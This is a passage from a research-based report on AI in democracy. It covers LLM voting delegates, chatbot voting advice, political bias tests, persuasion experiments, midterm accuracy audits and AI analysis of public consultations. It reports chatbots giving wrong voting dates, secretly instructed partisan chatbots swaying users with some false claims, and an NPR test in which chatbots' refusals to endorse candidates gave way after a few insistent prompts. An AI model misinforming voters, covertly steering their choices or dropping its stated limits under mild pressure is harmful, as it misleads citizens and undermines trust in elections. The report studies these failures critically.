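Without personal details, GPT-4 voted as if students cared mostly about transport, and gave free bicycle repair workshops more than five times as many votes as the students did. Persona prompts based on each student's stated interests raised GPT-4's τ with the students' ranking from 0.39 to 0.54, and LLaMA-2's from −0.04 to 0.12. But GPT-4 then followed those interests more closely than the students did. The students gave only about half their votes to projects in their own district or favourite category, perhaps because they were also thinking of other residents.

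The researchers also tried to make the AI votes more varied by raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less likely words more often. Without personas, GPT-4 came closest to the students' ranking at a temperature of 1, but its voters chose very similar projects. At 1.5, the average difference between two voters' selections rose from 0.44 to 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, while agreement with the students' ranking (τ) fell from 0.39 to 0.37. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may be a reasonable balance. But the added variety is random, so it can make a simulated electorate look as diverse as a real one without giving the city any more information about what different residents want.

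Both models are now several generations old, and current ones may be more consistent. A city could easily check this by running the same vote with several list orders and ballot formats.

### How equal shares handles a wrong vote

Many cities fund projects in order of votes until the money runs out, so a slim majority can take the whole budget. The method of equal shares divides the budget equally among the voters. A project wins only if its supporters can pay for it from their own shares, and they can't spend that money again on other projects.

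Suppose 11 voters have a budget of 110 and three projects cost 50 each. Six voters want projects A1 and A2, and five want B. If the city funds the most popular projects first, A1 and A2 win with six votes each. Only 10 is left, so B's supporters get nothing.

Under equal shares, each voter controls 10. The six A supporters have 60 between them. They buy A1 and have 10 left, which is too little for A2. The five B supporters have exactly 50 and buy B.

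The table shows what happens if an AI delegate gets one voter wrong. A1 wins any tie with A2.

| Votes counted | Most popular first | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: 6 for A1 and A2, 5 for B | A1 and A2 | A1 and B |
| One A supporter predicted as B: 5 and 6 | B and A1 | A1 and B |
| One B supporter predicted as A: 7 and 4 | A1 and A2 | A1 only |

In the second row, a single error makes A2 lose its place when the most popular projects are chosen first. Under equal shares the winners stay the same, because the five remaining A supporters still have the 50 they need for A1.

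The opposite error, in the third row, reverses the advantage. B's four remaining supporters have only 40 between them, so B loses under equal shares, while the winners under the other rule do not change. If the city then spent the leftover 60 on the most popular remaining project, it would fund A2, and B's supporters would again get nothing. Equal shares protects a project only if its supporters have more money than it costs. If B had cost 40, the four could still have paid for it.

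In a larger vote, the method of equal shares keeps a neighbourhood's loss roughly proportional to the error. If AI delegates wrongly assign 10% of its voters to other projects, the neighbourhood loses 10% of its spending power. Under a rule that funds the most popular projects first, the same error may make no difference, or the neighbourhood may lose all its funding. But if a model misreads the preferences of most of the neighbourhood's voters, neither rule can recover what is missing from the ballots.

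### Results from 363 simulated elections

*Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) tested these rules with more than 50,000 AI personas in 363 elections. The elections reran five sets of real votes, varying the models, personal details, ballot formats and counting rules. Three sets came from the US presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020, and two from Aarau in Switzerland, where residents chose among five hypothetical projects in a survey and then among 33 real ones in the city's 2023 participatory budget.

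The researchers measured how well a persona matched a voter by comparing the options in pairs and checking how often the persona reproduced the voter's preference. The average match was 84.5% for the US elections, 28% for the Aarau survey and 5.7% for the real Aarau vote. With 33 projects to choose from, a persona can easily pick the wrong few and miss nearly all of the voter's preferences.

The collective results were much closer. For the Aarau votes, the match between the winners chosen by AI voters and by real ones averaged 69.9% under equal shares and a second proportional rule, Phragmén's. That was 31.6% higher than when the most popular projects were funded first. This was partly because equal shares funds more projects, which makes overlap more likely. With the same number of winners compared under both rules, the match was still 22.8% higher.

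Majumdar and colleagues attribute this to cheap and mid-priced projects, which need few supporters under equal shares and so tend to win even when some votes are wrong. When the researchers removed 80% of Aarau's voters at random, 84% of the winning projects still won. Much of the resilience therefore comes from the counting rule, and the AI votes may still be poor. A conventional prediction model trained on the same personal details matched the voters slightly better than the LLMs did.

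A stable result can still be a bad one. A rule that funded the same cheap projects whatever residents wanted would pick the same winners from AI delegates' votes as from residents' own. Equal shares does respond to votes, but a city considering it for use with AI delegates should also check that the winners change when residents' preferences do.

### Delegates for people who abstain

Low turnout is the main practical argument for AI delegates in local votes. In Aarau, about 12% of eligible people voted (1,703 of 14,310), according to *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025).

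Majumdar and colleagues tested whether AI delegates could make up for missing votes, using 252 Aarau voters who had also completed surveys before and after the vote. They removed the ballots of voters who resembled likely abstainers because they had weak digital skills, little interest in politics or low trust in institutions. They recounted the votes, then added AI ballots in place of the missing ones and measured how much of the lost match with the full result these restored. If removing voters cut the match to 80% and the delegates raised it to 90%, the recovery would be 50%.

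The delegates brought the result closer to the original. Under equal shares, recovery was up to 50% higher for voters with low political engagement than for voters chosen at random, about 40% higher for those with weak digital skills, and 25% higher for those with low trust. The delegates often restored winning projects that had dropped out when these voters' ballots were missing.

However, everyone in this test had voted and filled in two surveys, and the roughly 12,600 people who abstained could differ from them in some ways. The delegates also knew which kinds of projects each person preferred. Removing that information reduced the match by 18.1%, more than removing any other kind of detail. A city would seldom have such answers from people who ignore its surveys, and if it did, it could consider them directly.

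Delegates may be more useful for people who usually vote but miss some meetings. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (Shah, Abels and colleagues, 2025) simulated groups of 20 voters making 50 consecutive decisions under rules that give more weight to people who have lost often. A simple statistical model learned each voter's preferences from their past votes and voted for them when they were absent. Results stayed about as fair as with full attendance until people missed more than half the votes, which left the delegates too few past votes to learn from.

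The test conditions were favourable because the simulated voters had fixed preferences and chose by almost the same formula that the delegates used to predict them. Real residents may change their minds, and they may skip precisely the votes on which their views are unusual.

### Consent and the meaning of abstention

Even an accurate delegate may misrepresent someone who did not want to vote. *Representing Silence in Politics* describes how abstention can express satisfaction with the likely winner, indifference between the options, protest, or a belief that nobody will listen. A delegate told to choose a project would record a vote for one in all of these cases. A "none of the above" option would help only if the delegate could tell protest from indifference, and a list of project preferences may not show the difference.

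Some people abstain to leave a decision to those it affects more, which *Democratic Non-Participation* (MacKenzie and Moore, 2020) argues can be democratic. A resident without children might have a favourite playground design but leave the choice to parents. An AI delegate that correctly predicted her favourite and voted for it would defeat her purpose in abstaining.

People who abstain are often poorer than those who vote, and governments can easily ignore them. Shah and colleagues reject the idea that absent voters have accepted whatever the others decide, since illness or other barriers may have kept them away. That is a good reason to make voting easier or to offer delegates, but not voting doesn't show that someone agrees to be represented by software either. Majumdar and colleagues exclude deliberate abstainers from their proposal and want delegates to be a temporary aid that helps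 people return to voting.

Letting residents opt in, set a delegate's instructions and withdraw it at any time is the obvious safeguard, but few may check what the delegate does. Low and colleagues report that on the Habermolt website, only 8 of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, while some may never have looked. Checking would be even harder with the frequent ballots of hundreds of questions envisioned in AI Frontiers.

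Existing rules for human proxies offer a partial model. According to The Carter Center's *Election Obligations & Standards Database*, the Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, calls for very strict rules on proxy voting and a limit on how many proxies one voter may hold. Ten thousand AI delegates could formally comply with such a limit by each representing one resident, but if they all ran on one model, its errors could still move thousands of votes at once.

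## What happens when voters ask a chatbot how to vote

Voters can ignore a chatbot's bad advice only if they notice it is bad. In Dutch and German tests, chatbots recommended a few parties far too often. Before the US midterms of November 2026, researchers also found that chatbots gave wrong or outdated voting dates and rules.

### How a voting advice application finds a match

Many European voters already use a voting advice application, a website that uses a published method to compare a user's answers to policy questions with the parties' positions. The German Wahl-O-Mat, one of the most popular, measures how far each party is from the user and gives more weight to the issues she cares about.

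Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, use a formula of this kind to score the match between a voter and party j, which political scientists call congruence:

Congruenceⱼ = −Σ wᵢ × |xᵢ − zᵢⱼ|

Here xᵢ is the voter's position on issue i, zᵢⱼ is party j's position, and wᵢ is the issue's importance to the voter. The sum runs over all issues. A party that agrees with the voter on everything scores 0, and each disagreement lowers the score.

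Suppose a voter rates her position on three issues from 1 to 11 and the importance of each issue from 1 to 5. On the first issue, 11 means more social services and higher taxes; on the second, tighter limits on immigration; and on the third, putting economic growth ahead of climate protection.

| Issue | Voter | Importance | Party A | Party B | Weighted distance to A | Weighted distance to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
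| Taxes and services | 8 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| Immigration | 7 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 2 × 0 = 0 |
| Climate and growth | 4 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Total | | | | | 16 | 26 |

Party A scores −16 and Party B −26, so A is the better match. If the voter held the same opinions but rated immigration 5 and taxes 2, A would score −25 and B −14, and B would come first.

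The result is not neutral even though the formula is published, because the match can change depending on which issues the designers choose, where they place each party and how they combine the answers. But a party can object if the site has misplaced it, and a voter can redo the calculation. A chatbot can also give reasons for its recommendation, often citing the same issues, but nobody can confirm that those reasons produced it. Unless the chatbot searches the web, it will miss promises parties made after its training ended.

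### The Dutch test of October 2025

Before the Dutch parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, compared four chatbots with two voting advice applications, Kieskompas and StemWijzer. It reported in *AP warns* (2025) that the chatbots' first choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in more than 56% of cases, and in over 80% for one chatbot. D66, which narrowly finished first in the election, came up much less often. The Christian Democratic CDA was among several parties that the chatbots almost never put first, even when a user's answers exactly matched the party's positions.

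The popularity of the two favoured parties does not explain the result, since polls gave them just over a third of the vote between them, according to Torre News' *Dutch regulator issues AI election advice warning*. Advice should also depend on the user's views, not the polls. The failures on exact matches are the clearest evidence of a fault, because any reasonable matching method would put a party first for a voter who shares all its positions.

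The authority attributed these failures to the way chatbots work and urged companies to stop them from giving voting advice. A German study from November 2026 had more encouraging results for a newer model, though it too found a bias towards particular parties.

### Advice for 6,022 German voters

Atkinson and Saproza tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash on 6,022 people who had reported in a survey how they voted in Germany's 2025 federal election. They gave the model each person's positions on the three issues in the example above and the importance ratings, but no age, education or other personal details, and asked which party the person should vote for. They then applied the formula to the same answers, using experts' ratings of seven parties' positions.

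Gemini chose the same party as the formula for just under 70% of voters. For just over half of all voters, its choice matched their views better than the party they had voted for. For just over a third, it chose the party they had voted for, and for about 12% it chose a worse match. The average gain was equivalent to being about 1.5 points closer to one's party on a single issue of the highest importance.

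A party that matches a voter better on three issues is not necessarily a better choice, because people also judge leaders, past performance and many other policies. The formula always picks the closest party, so Gemini could at best equal it on this measure. The argument for using a chatbot therefore depends mostly on whom it could reach. Voting advice applications mainly attract young, highly educated people with a strong interest in politics, who need the least help.

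Less informed voters had more to gain from Gemini's advice. The predicted improvement over their actual vote was 43% larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most, and 32% larger for the least educated than for the most educated. Gemini's advice fell no further short of the formula for these groups than for others. By contrast, the simulated electorates and AI delegates described earlier tended to misrepresent less educated people. A likely reason for the difference is that Gemini was given each person's opinions and did not have to infer them from demographic details.

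But Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of the voters, while the formula matched about 19% with the party, and 15% said they had voted for it. It recommended the left-wing party Die Linke to fewer than 2%, compared with 5% for the formula. It also rarely recommended the BSW, a small party with both left-wing and right-wing positions.

Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the formula had matched with the centre-right CDU/CSU or the pro-business FDP. Gemini also recommended the centre-left SPD to many people whom the formula had matched with Die Linke. It usually identified the correct side of politics but chose the wrong party on that side. The Dutch chatbots may have made the same mistake, since they favoured one prominent party on the left and one on the right.

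Atkinson and Saproza suggest that the AfD may appear more often in Gemini's training data, or that Gemini may rate the CDU/CSU as more moderate on immigration than the experts do. They did not test either explanation. Because the error is systematic, it would not cancel out across many users. If one voter in 20 followed Gemini's advice, the AfD would gain about half a percentage point more than if the same people followed the formula. For comparison, the BSW missed the 5% threshold for entering parliament by about 0.02 points in the 2025 election.

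Real users might get better or worse advice than this. They would describe their views in words, perhaps over several messages, and the chatbot might also use earlier conversations. The study covered only one model, which received voters' answers in batches of 20, so one voter's answers could have affected another's advice.

### How researchers measure political slant

Gemini's preference for the AfD is surprising because most studies find that LLMs lean left. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025) describes how researchers have measured this by giving models political questionnaires, comparing their writing with the language of Democrats and Republicans in Congress, and asking them to complete sentences about political topics. In other studies, members of the public who rated the models' answers also saw a left-wing slant, and they preferred more neutral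 answers.

Questionnaires are the easiest way to test a chatbot for political bias, but they can be misleading. Many require the model to agree or disagree with a statement such as "the rich are too highly taxed". Models often decline to choose, so researchers add an instruction that forces them to. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that models gave different answers when they did not have to choose, when the forcing instruction changed, and when the statement was reworded. A voter who asks about taxes will usually get several paragraphs of argument, and a forced answer may not show whether those paragraphs favour one side, or which side they favour.

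A more realistic test gives a model matching requests from opposite sides, such as essays for and against a policy, and checks whether it puts equal effort into both. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) used 1,350 such pairs. Anthropic rated Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro even-handed in 97% of cases, its own Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, OpenAI's GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tested models with about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from neutral to heavily partisan. Answers scored as more biased if, for example, they presented an opinion as the model's own or covered only one side. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of OpenAI's earlier models, and it was most likely to show bias when the question was emotionally charged. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses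 showed signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so this figure is weak evidence about the political ones.

Both companies chose their own questions and used AI models to grade the answers, and both have since released newer models. Outside testers have been more critical. In a study by the company Forum AI, the biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while those from xAI's Grok mostly leaned right, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

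Tests of a model's essays and explanations may also fail to predict its voting advice. A model can write equally good essays for and against immigration and still misjudge which party best fits a voter's views. The same model can therefore give left-leaning answers and recommend a far-right party too often, so a developer has to test for both.

Most measurements also use a blank account, while a regular user's chatbot may remember her opinions. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu gave ChatGPT accounts four opinions typical of either Republicans or Democrats, then asked eight questions on other subjects. Answers to the Republican accounts mentioned the economy and local matters more often, while answers to the Democratic accounts more often mentioned democracy and global matters. The study was small, but it suggests that a single slant score may not describe what any particular user sees. In the New York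 Times article *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, Hsu reports that Massachusetts Institute of Technology researchers who study chatbots' answers about elections said it was too early to draw definite conclusions about systematic bias.

### Whether chatbots change people's minds

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, asked 299 Americans, about half Republicans and half Democrats, to form opinions on obscure political topics with the help of a chatbot. The participants also used a chatbot while acting as a mayor dividing spare money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. The researchers had secretly instructed some of the chatbots to respond as committed partisans of the left or right. People who used these chatbots moved towards the chatbot's side, even when it opposed their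 own. Those who said they knew more about AI moved somewhat less.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots that openly argued for a candidate. Their first experiment involved 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. On a 100-point scale of candidate preference, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, roughly four times the effect of video advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. A chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland shifted opposition voters by about 10 points.

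The chatbots persuaded people mainly by offering facts and evidence, and those that could not use facts were much less persuasive. But some of the claims were wrong, and chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training models to persuade made them as much as 51% more persuasive, but the methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to reduce accuracy.

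These experiments probably overstate the effect of an ordinary chatbot on an election. A four-point shift on a preference scale can occur without 4% of voters changing sides, because most may only become a little less sure of their choice. The participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics, which few voters do, and the chatbots had instructions to take a side. No study has yet measured how many votes a mild, unintended slant would change.

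Chatbots can also inform people. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) reported randomised trials with 2,858 people in Britain. Those who researched political issues with a chatbot came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, improving about as much as those who searched the web themselves.

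### Audits before the US midterms

Voters also ask chatbots how to register, when to vote and who is standing. McQue (2026) covered the misleading answers they can receive in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, a report for the broadcaster NPR on 2 November, the day before the midterms. The report drew on an audit for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) report in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that the audit had collected 151,872 answers from seven AI products by late October.

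Other groups also ran audits. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, tested six models in English and Spanish for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) covered ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, and Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports its results for elections.

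| Audit | Questions | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United, January–February | Voting and candidates, three states | A verifiable factual error | 0% |
| Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner, October | All questions, including candidates | A clear factual error | 5.1% |
| Same audit | How, when and where to vote | An outdated or inaccurate fact | 13.9% |
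| De la Fuente and colleagues, June | Voting rules, ten states, in English | Incomplete, outdated or inaccurate | 29% |
| Forum AI, via Bloomberg, published in May | Elections | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Same study | Elections | A failure on accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |

Much of the difference comes from what each group counted as a failure. In the audit by de la Fuente and colleagues, 16% of the English answers were correct but left out something a voter might need, and only 12% were outdated or inaccurate, close to the 13.9% in the October audit. States United's 0% also excludes incomplete answers. In the same round of tests, ChatGPT left out candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor.

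The error rate a study finds also depends on which products it tests. De la Fuente and colleagues rated 89% of GPT-5.5's English answers accurate and complete, compared with 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 61% for Meta's Muse Spark. In the October audit, ChatGPT's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated one time in ten, Copilot's one in four and Claude's one in three. States United tested only ChatGPT and Google's AI, and both companies' models did well in the ten-state audit. States United would probably have found a higher error rate if it had included weaker products.

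Results also depend on how hard the questions are. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or past controversies, so their results do not describe the country as a whole. The Washington Post set a harder task by asking chatbots for 3,000 complete voter guides. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the chatbots failed to find the congressional district for an exact address 48% of the time. When they did name a district, it was wrong 22% of the time, so only about 41% of attempts produced the right one. One ChatGPT guide for Missouri included a Senate seat that was not up for election.

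Anthropic also objected that some of the October audit's testing went through an interface for software developers, where some of Claude's safeguards might not have been active. The auditors replied that they had compared Claude's answers there with those on its website and found them similar, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). De la Fuente and colleagues also used developer interfaces for five of their six models, and they asked each question only once, so their rankings are approximate.

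Even a small share of wrong answers can prevent people from casting a valid vote. In the October audit, 5.9% of answers about how to vote were judged capable of causing someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude gave registration deadlines for one Michigan district that were later than the real ones. In the ten-state audit, Muse Spark twice gave the election date as 4 November, a day late.

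Chatbots gave worse answers in Spanish than in English. De la Fuente and colleagues rated 71% of the English answers accurate and complete but only 55% of the Spanish ones, and every model did worse in Spanish. In the October audit, 32% of voting questions asked in Spanish led to a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

Chatbots handled false claims better. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked leading questions about topics like voting by noncitizens and tampering with voter rolls, no model endorsed the misleading claim more than 4% of the time. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. One possible reason is that journalists have probably written a lot about the best-known false claims, while a county's new deadline may appear on only one official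 page.

These results can go out of date quickly. In late 2025, States United found error rates of 6.9% for Google's AI and 8.2% for ChatGPT, a few months before it found 0%. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) calls for continuous checks so that policymakers and the public can see how these systems affect politics.

### Refusals, official links and published matching

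Before the 2024 presidential election, OpenAI said it had instructed ChatGPT not to recommend candidates, even when users asked directly. Nix (2026) reports in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* that by September 2026, Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were answering more questions about the midterms, though the companies still discouraged endorsements.

In NPR's own test, according to Bot Mutiny, reporters posing as a liberal, a conservative and an independent asked five chatbots about races in New York. All five at first declined to recommend anyone. After two or three prompts, often including a claim to be in a hurry, ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Meta AI gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative. None gave a list to the independent, and Gemini refused all three.

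OpenAI replied that the test was designed to draw out a particular response and did not represent normal use. Anthropic said that users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude in one week of September. Even so, a refusal that gives way under slight pressure is a poor safeguard, because it stops only people who accept the first answer. Those who persist get a recommendation with no published method behind it.

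When chatbots decline a wider range of election questions, they can also withhold useful information. In February 2026, Google's AI began to replace its written answers to many election questions with lists of links. States United found that the written answers had mentioned a state's official election website 55.6% of the time. The lists included no text recommending one.

The best response to a question about how to vote is probably a short answer with a link to the election office responsible for the rules. ChatGPT mentioned a state election site in 88.2% of its answers about polling places but in only 33.6% of its answers to other questions, so it could mention these sites more often. The official pages also need to be usable, but only 15% of the official sources cited in Spanish answers in the October audit were in Spanish.

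But an official link will not help someone choose between candidates, and few voters will research every race themselves. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that critics should consider what voters would do without AI. He would prefer tools that use a curated and verified database of candidates' positions.

A chatbot could combine such a database with a published formula. The chatbot would explain the issues, ask follow-up questions and turn the voter's replies into positions and importance ratings, and the formula would calculate the match. Conversation would still make the process easy, which may attract people who avoid long questionnaires, and the final calculation would be open to inspection. Researchers have already tried chatbots that explain the questions in voting advice applications.

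A chatbot that matches voters with parties or candidates would work best in countries such as Germany, where a few national parties take positions on the same issues. On a US ballot with dozens of local contests, many candidates may have published very little, and Velez warns that current tools probably favour the more vocal ones. The chatbot could also misunderstand the voter and enter the wrong numbers, so it should show her those numbers and let her correct them before it calculates a match.

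## What is lost when AI summarises public opinion

People who comment on a government proposal rarely find out how an AI tool classified their comments, so they have less chance to correct a misunderstanding than a voter talking to a chatbot. In British tests, these tools sorted comments about as consistently as people did, though one rarely flagged arguments missing from its list of themes. An audit of 18 LLMs found that their summaries covered minority opinions less well than others.

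Suppose a city plans to close its library for six months to replace the roof, and 15,000 residents send comments. Fifteen of them point out that the library has the only wheelchair-accessible toilet in the town centre. Only 0.1% of the comments mention this, but it may be the most useful thing the council could learn. Staff collect the comments, remove duplicates, draw up a list of themes, assign each comment to themes and write a summary. The point about the toilet can disappear at any of these steps.

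### Collecting comments

Difficult official language may keep some residents from commenting. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes iDem, an EU-funded project that develops AI tools for people with intellectual disabilities, older people and migrants. Its researchers found that 92% to 96% of sentences in documents from the European Parliament and the United Nations needed simplifying. An LLM can simplify these sentences and help people turn a personal story into the structured argument that officials expect.

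A chatbot that writes a whole comment may leave out the person's own experience. *DOCKET* (2026) compared LLM-written comments on proposed US regulations with comments from the public. Procedural points made up 60% of the claims in the LLM comments and 16% of those in the human ones. Only 0.8% of the LLM claims drew on personal experience. A resident who asked for a comment about her library might end up sending a paragraph on the council's duty to consult. She would probably keep more of her own point if she wrote a draft and asked the chatbot only to tidy it, though the study did not test this.

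### Duplicates and AI-written mass submissions

Campaigns often give supporters a letter to sign and send. In US environmental rulemaking, about a third of the comments that *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026) analysed belonged to clusters of near-identical letters. Counting each cluster once prevents a campaign from drowning out everyone else, but it can also remove what individuals added. If a resident adds 20 words of her own to a 200-word template, the template still makes up 91% of her comment, so a filter that removes anything more than 90% similar will delete her addition too.

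A safer method is to record how many people sent the letter and analyse any text they added separately. The Independent Water Commission (2025), which reviewed water regulation in England and Wales, received 50,114 responses, 48,345 of them through four campaigns. It merged campaign answers with the others only where the questions matched, and described the remaining campaign answers in a separate section, so readers could see where a campaign had increased the numbers.

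LLMs make campaigns harder to spot because they can word every letter differently. In June 2025 the air quality regulator for the Los Angeles area voted 7–5 against rules to phase out gas-powered appliances, after receiving more than 20,000 comments opposing them. A Los Angeles Times investigation, reprinted in Government Technology, traced the comments to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". The regulator's staff contacted a small sample of the named senders, and several said they had never written or authorised the messages, according to CleanTechnica's *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026).

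It is unclear how much of the text AI wrote. Planning Magazine says only that an AI platform "may have helped generate" the emails. It is also unclear whether the emails changed the result, though the board would have split evenly if one member had switched sides.

Large-scale fraud in a public consultation does not require an LLM. Black (2026), in *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?*, quotes a newspaper account of a University of Edinburgh study of a 2023 British consultation on vaping. The health department had judged 76% of the 118,756 responses fraudulent. Nearly all of the fake responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes in their multiple-choice answers. After officials excluded them, 79.6% of the remaining responses supported the plans.

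The health department caught these responses with bot-detection software, but such software may work less well on fluent, varied text. Contacting a random sample of senders is a cheap alternative. If 5% of comments were fake, a sample of 50 would have a 92% chance of including at least one fake, although some people would not reply. Agencies could also require every sender to confirm by email, or make campaign organisers disclose who paid them. Strict identity checks would stop more fraud but might deter people who have reason to fear giving their names.

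Officials should check whether a real person approved a message, not whether AI wrote it. A migrant may use a chatbot to express a sincere view in English, and someone can type a fake comment by hand. Officials can also reduce the incentive to cheat by treating a consultation as a search for arguments and evidence, so that 20,000 copies of an argument count for little more than one.

### Finding the themes

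Without AI, analysts usually read a sample of comments and draw up a list of themes from it. Britain's Department for Transport recommends a sample of 100 to 200. If a share p of all comments makes a particular point, the chance of finding it at least once in a random sample of n comments is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Only one comment in 1,000 mentions the toilet. A sample of 150 comments would have a 14% chance of including the point, so the traditional method would probably miss it.

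An AI tool can process every comment and still lose rare points when it merges similar themes. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes a tool that runs LLMs over the comments several times, shuffling the order each time, then uses more LLM calls to merge similar themes into a final list. In that step, "no accessible toilet" could become part of "disruption during building work". When the Scottish government used Consult, a similar tool built by a UK government team, officials had to split a theme about all legally protected characteristics into a separate theme for each one.

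The department tested its tool on 11 questions for which human analysts had already identified themes. The tool found 124 of their 165 themes, or 75%, ranging from 57% to 85% by question. Half of the themes it produced matched none of the human ones. Some of these may have been invented or trivial, and others real points that the analysts had missed. The evaluation could not separate them because another LLM did the matching.

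In live consultations, officials read a random sample of comments and corrected the tool's lists of themes. The tool had found 90% of the themes on the final lists. This figure is probably too high, because people who start from a list tend to keep what is on it. The department had also improved the tool before some of these consultations.

The tool runs a separate search for rare but important points, which the department calls "golden insights". This search is the feature most likely to pick up the comment about the toilet. In tests, it found 90% of the insights on the final lists, but officials had seen its suggestions before the lists were final. The department has not compared the tool's insights with a list that people drew up independently.

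### Assigning comments to themes

Once officials approve the list, an LLM decides which themes each comment mentions. Researchers usually compare its labels with a person's by using the F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P, or precision, is the share of the tool's themes that the person also assigned. R, or recall, is the share of the person's themes that the tool found. If the tool assigns themes A and B to a comment, and the person assigns A, B and C, then P is 1, R is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. The evaluations average F1 over all comments.

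*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reported the results for the Scottish consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures. The Water Commission's results come from the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*.

| Test | How people labelled the comments | F1, tool and people | F1, between people |
|---|---|---|---|
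| Consult, Scotland | Corrected the tool's labels | 0.76 | 0.81, from an earlier test |
| Consult, Water Commission | Two groups of experts | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Department for Transport, 11 questions | Worked independently | 0.75 | Not included |
| Department for Transport, live consultations | Corrected the tool's labels | 0.93 | Not included |

People often disagree about themes, so a perfect score is unrealistic, and these tools come close to the human standard. They are also far cheaper. Consult sorted the Water Commission's responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent another 22 hours checking them. But the government's announcement compares how often Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of experts (83%) with how often the groups agreed with each other (55%). This is misleading because Consult had two chances to find a match and each group had only one.

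The average score is also a poor measure of how well a tool detects rare themes. If a tool labels 990 of 1,000 comments perfectly but misses one of the two themes in each of the other 10, those 10 comments score 0.67 each and the average is still 0.997. If the missed theme is the toilet, and no other comments mention it, it will not appear in the results at all.

In Scotland, Consult appears to have treated some people with an unusual reason as if they had none. It could label a comment "Other" if the comment's argument was not on the list. It did so 47 times, while the reviewers used the label 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they removed the label "No Reason Given".

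Some of these mistakes were made by reviewers, who also used "Other" to mark negative comments or because they had overlooked a suitable theme. They later concluded that Consult's first, longer list had included most of the missing themes, and that they should have changed its suggestions less. The unusual arguments were therefore lost partly when people and software shortened the list. Showing officials both lists and a sample of comments that fit no theme would make these losses easier to catch.

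Themes moved about one place in the ranking on average, an effect Makinson and colleagues considered negligible. But in two questions a theme moved five places, and in another the two most common themes swapped places, which might matter to a minister who wants to know the public's main concern.

Dialect and imperfect English could also lead to errors. The Department for Transport used 3,612 answers to three questions to compare its tool's accuracy across age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender and first language. It found no consistent disadvantage for any group. But the participants came from an online research panel, and only seven had no formal qualifications and only 11 were aged 70 or over, so the test included very few of the people most likely to write in ways the tool misinterprets. The test also covered only how the tool assigned comments to themes. A tool that handles a dialect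 poorly could also leave its speakers' concerns off the list of themes.

The department found that the model gave every label a probability close to 1, including labels that reviewers thought were wrong. Staff therefore cannot find the errors simply by checking the labels with low probabilities.

### Writing the summary

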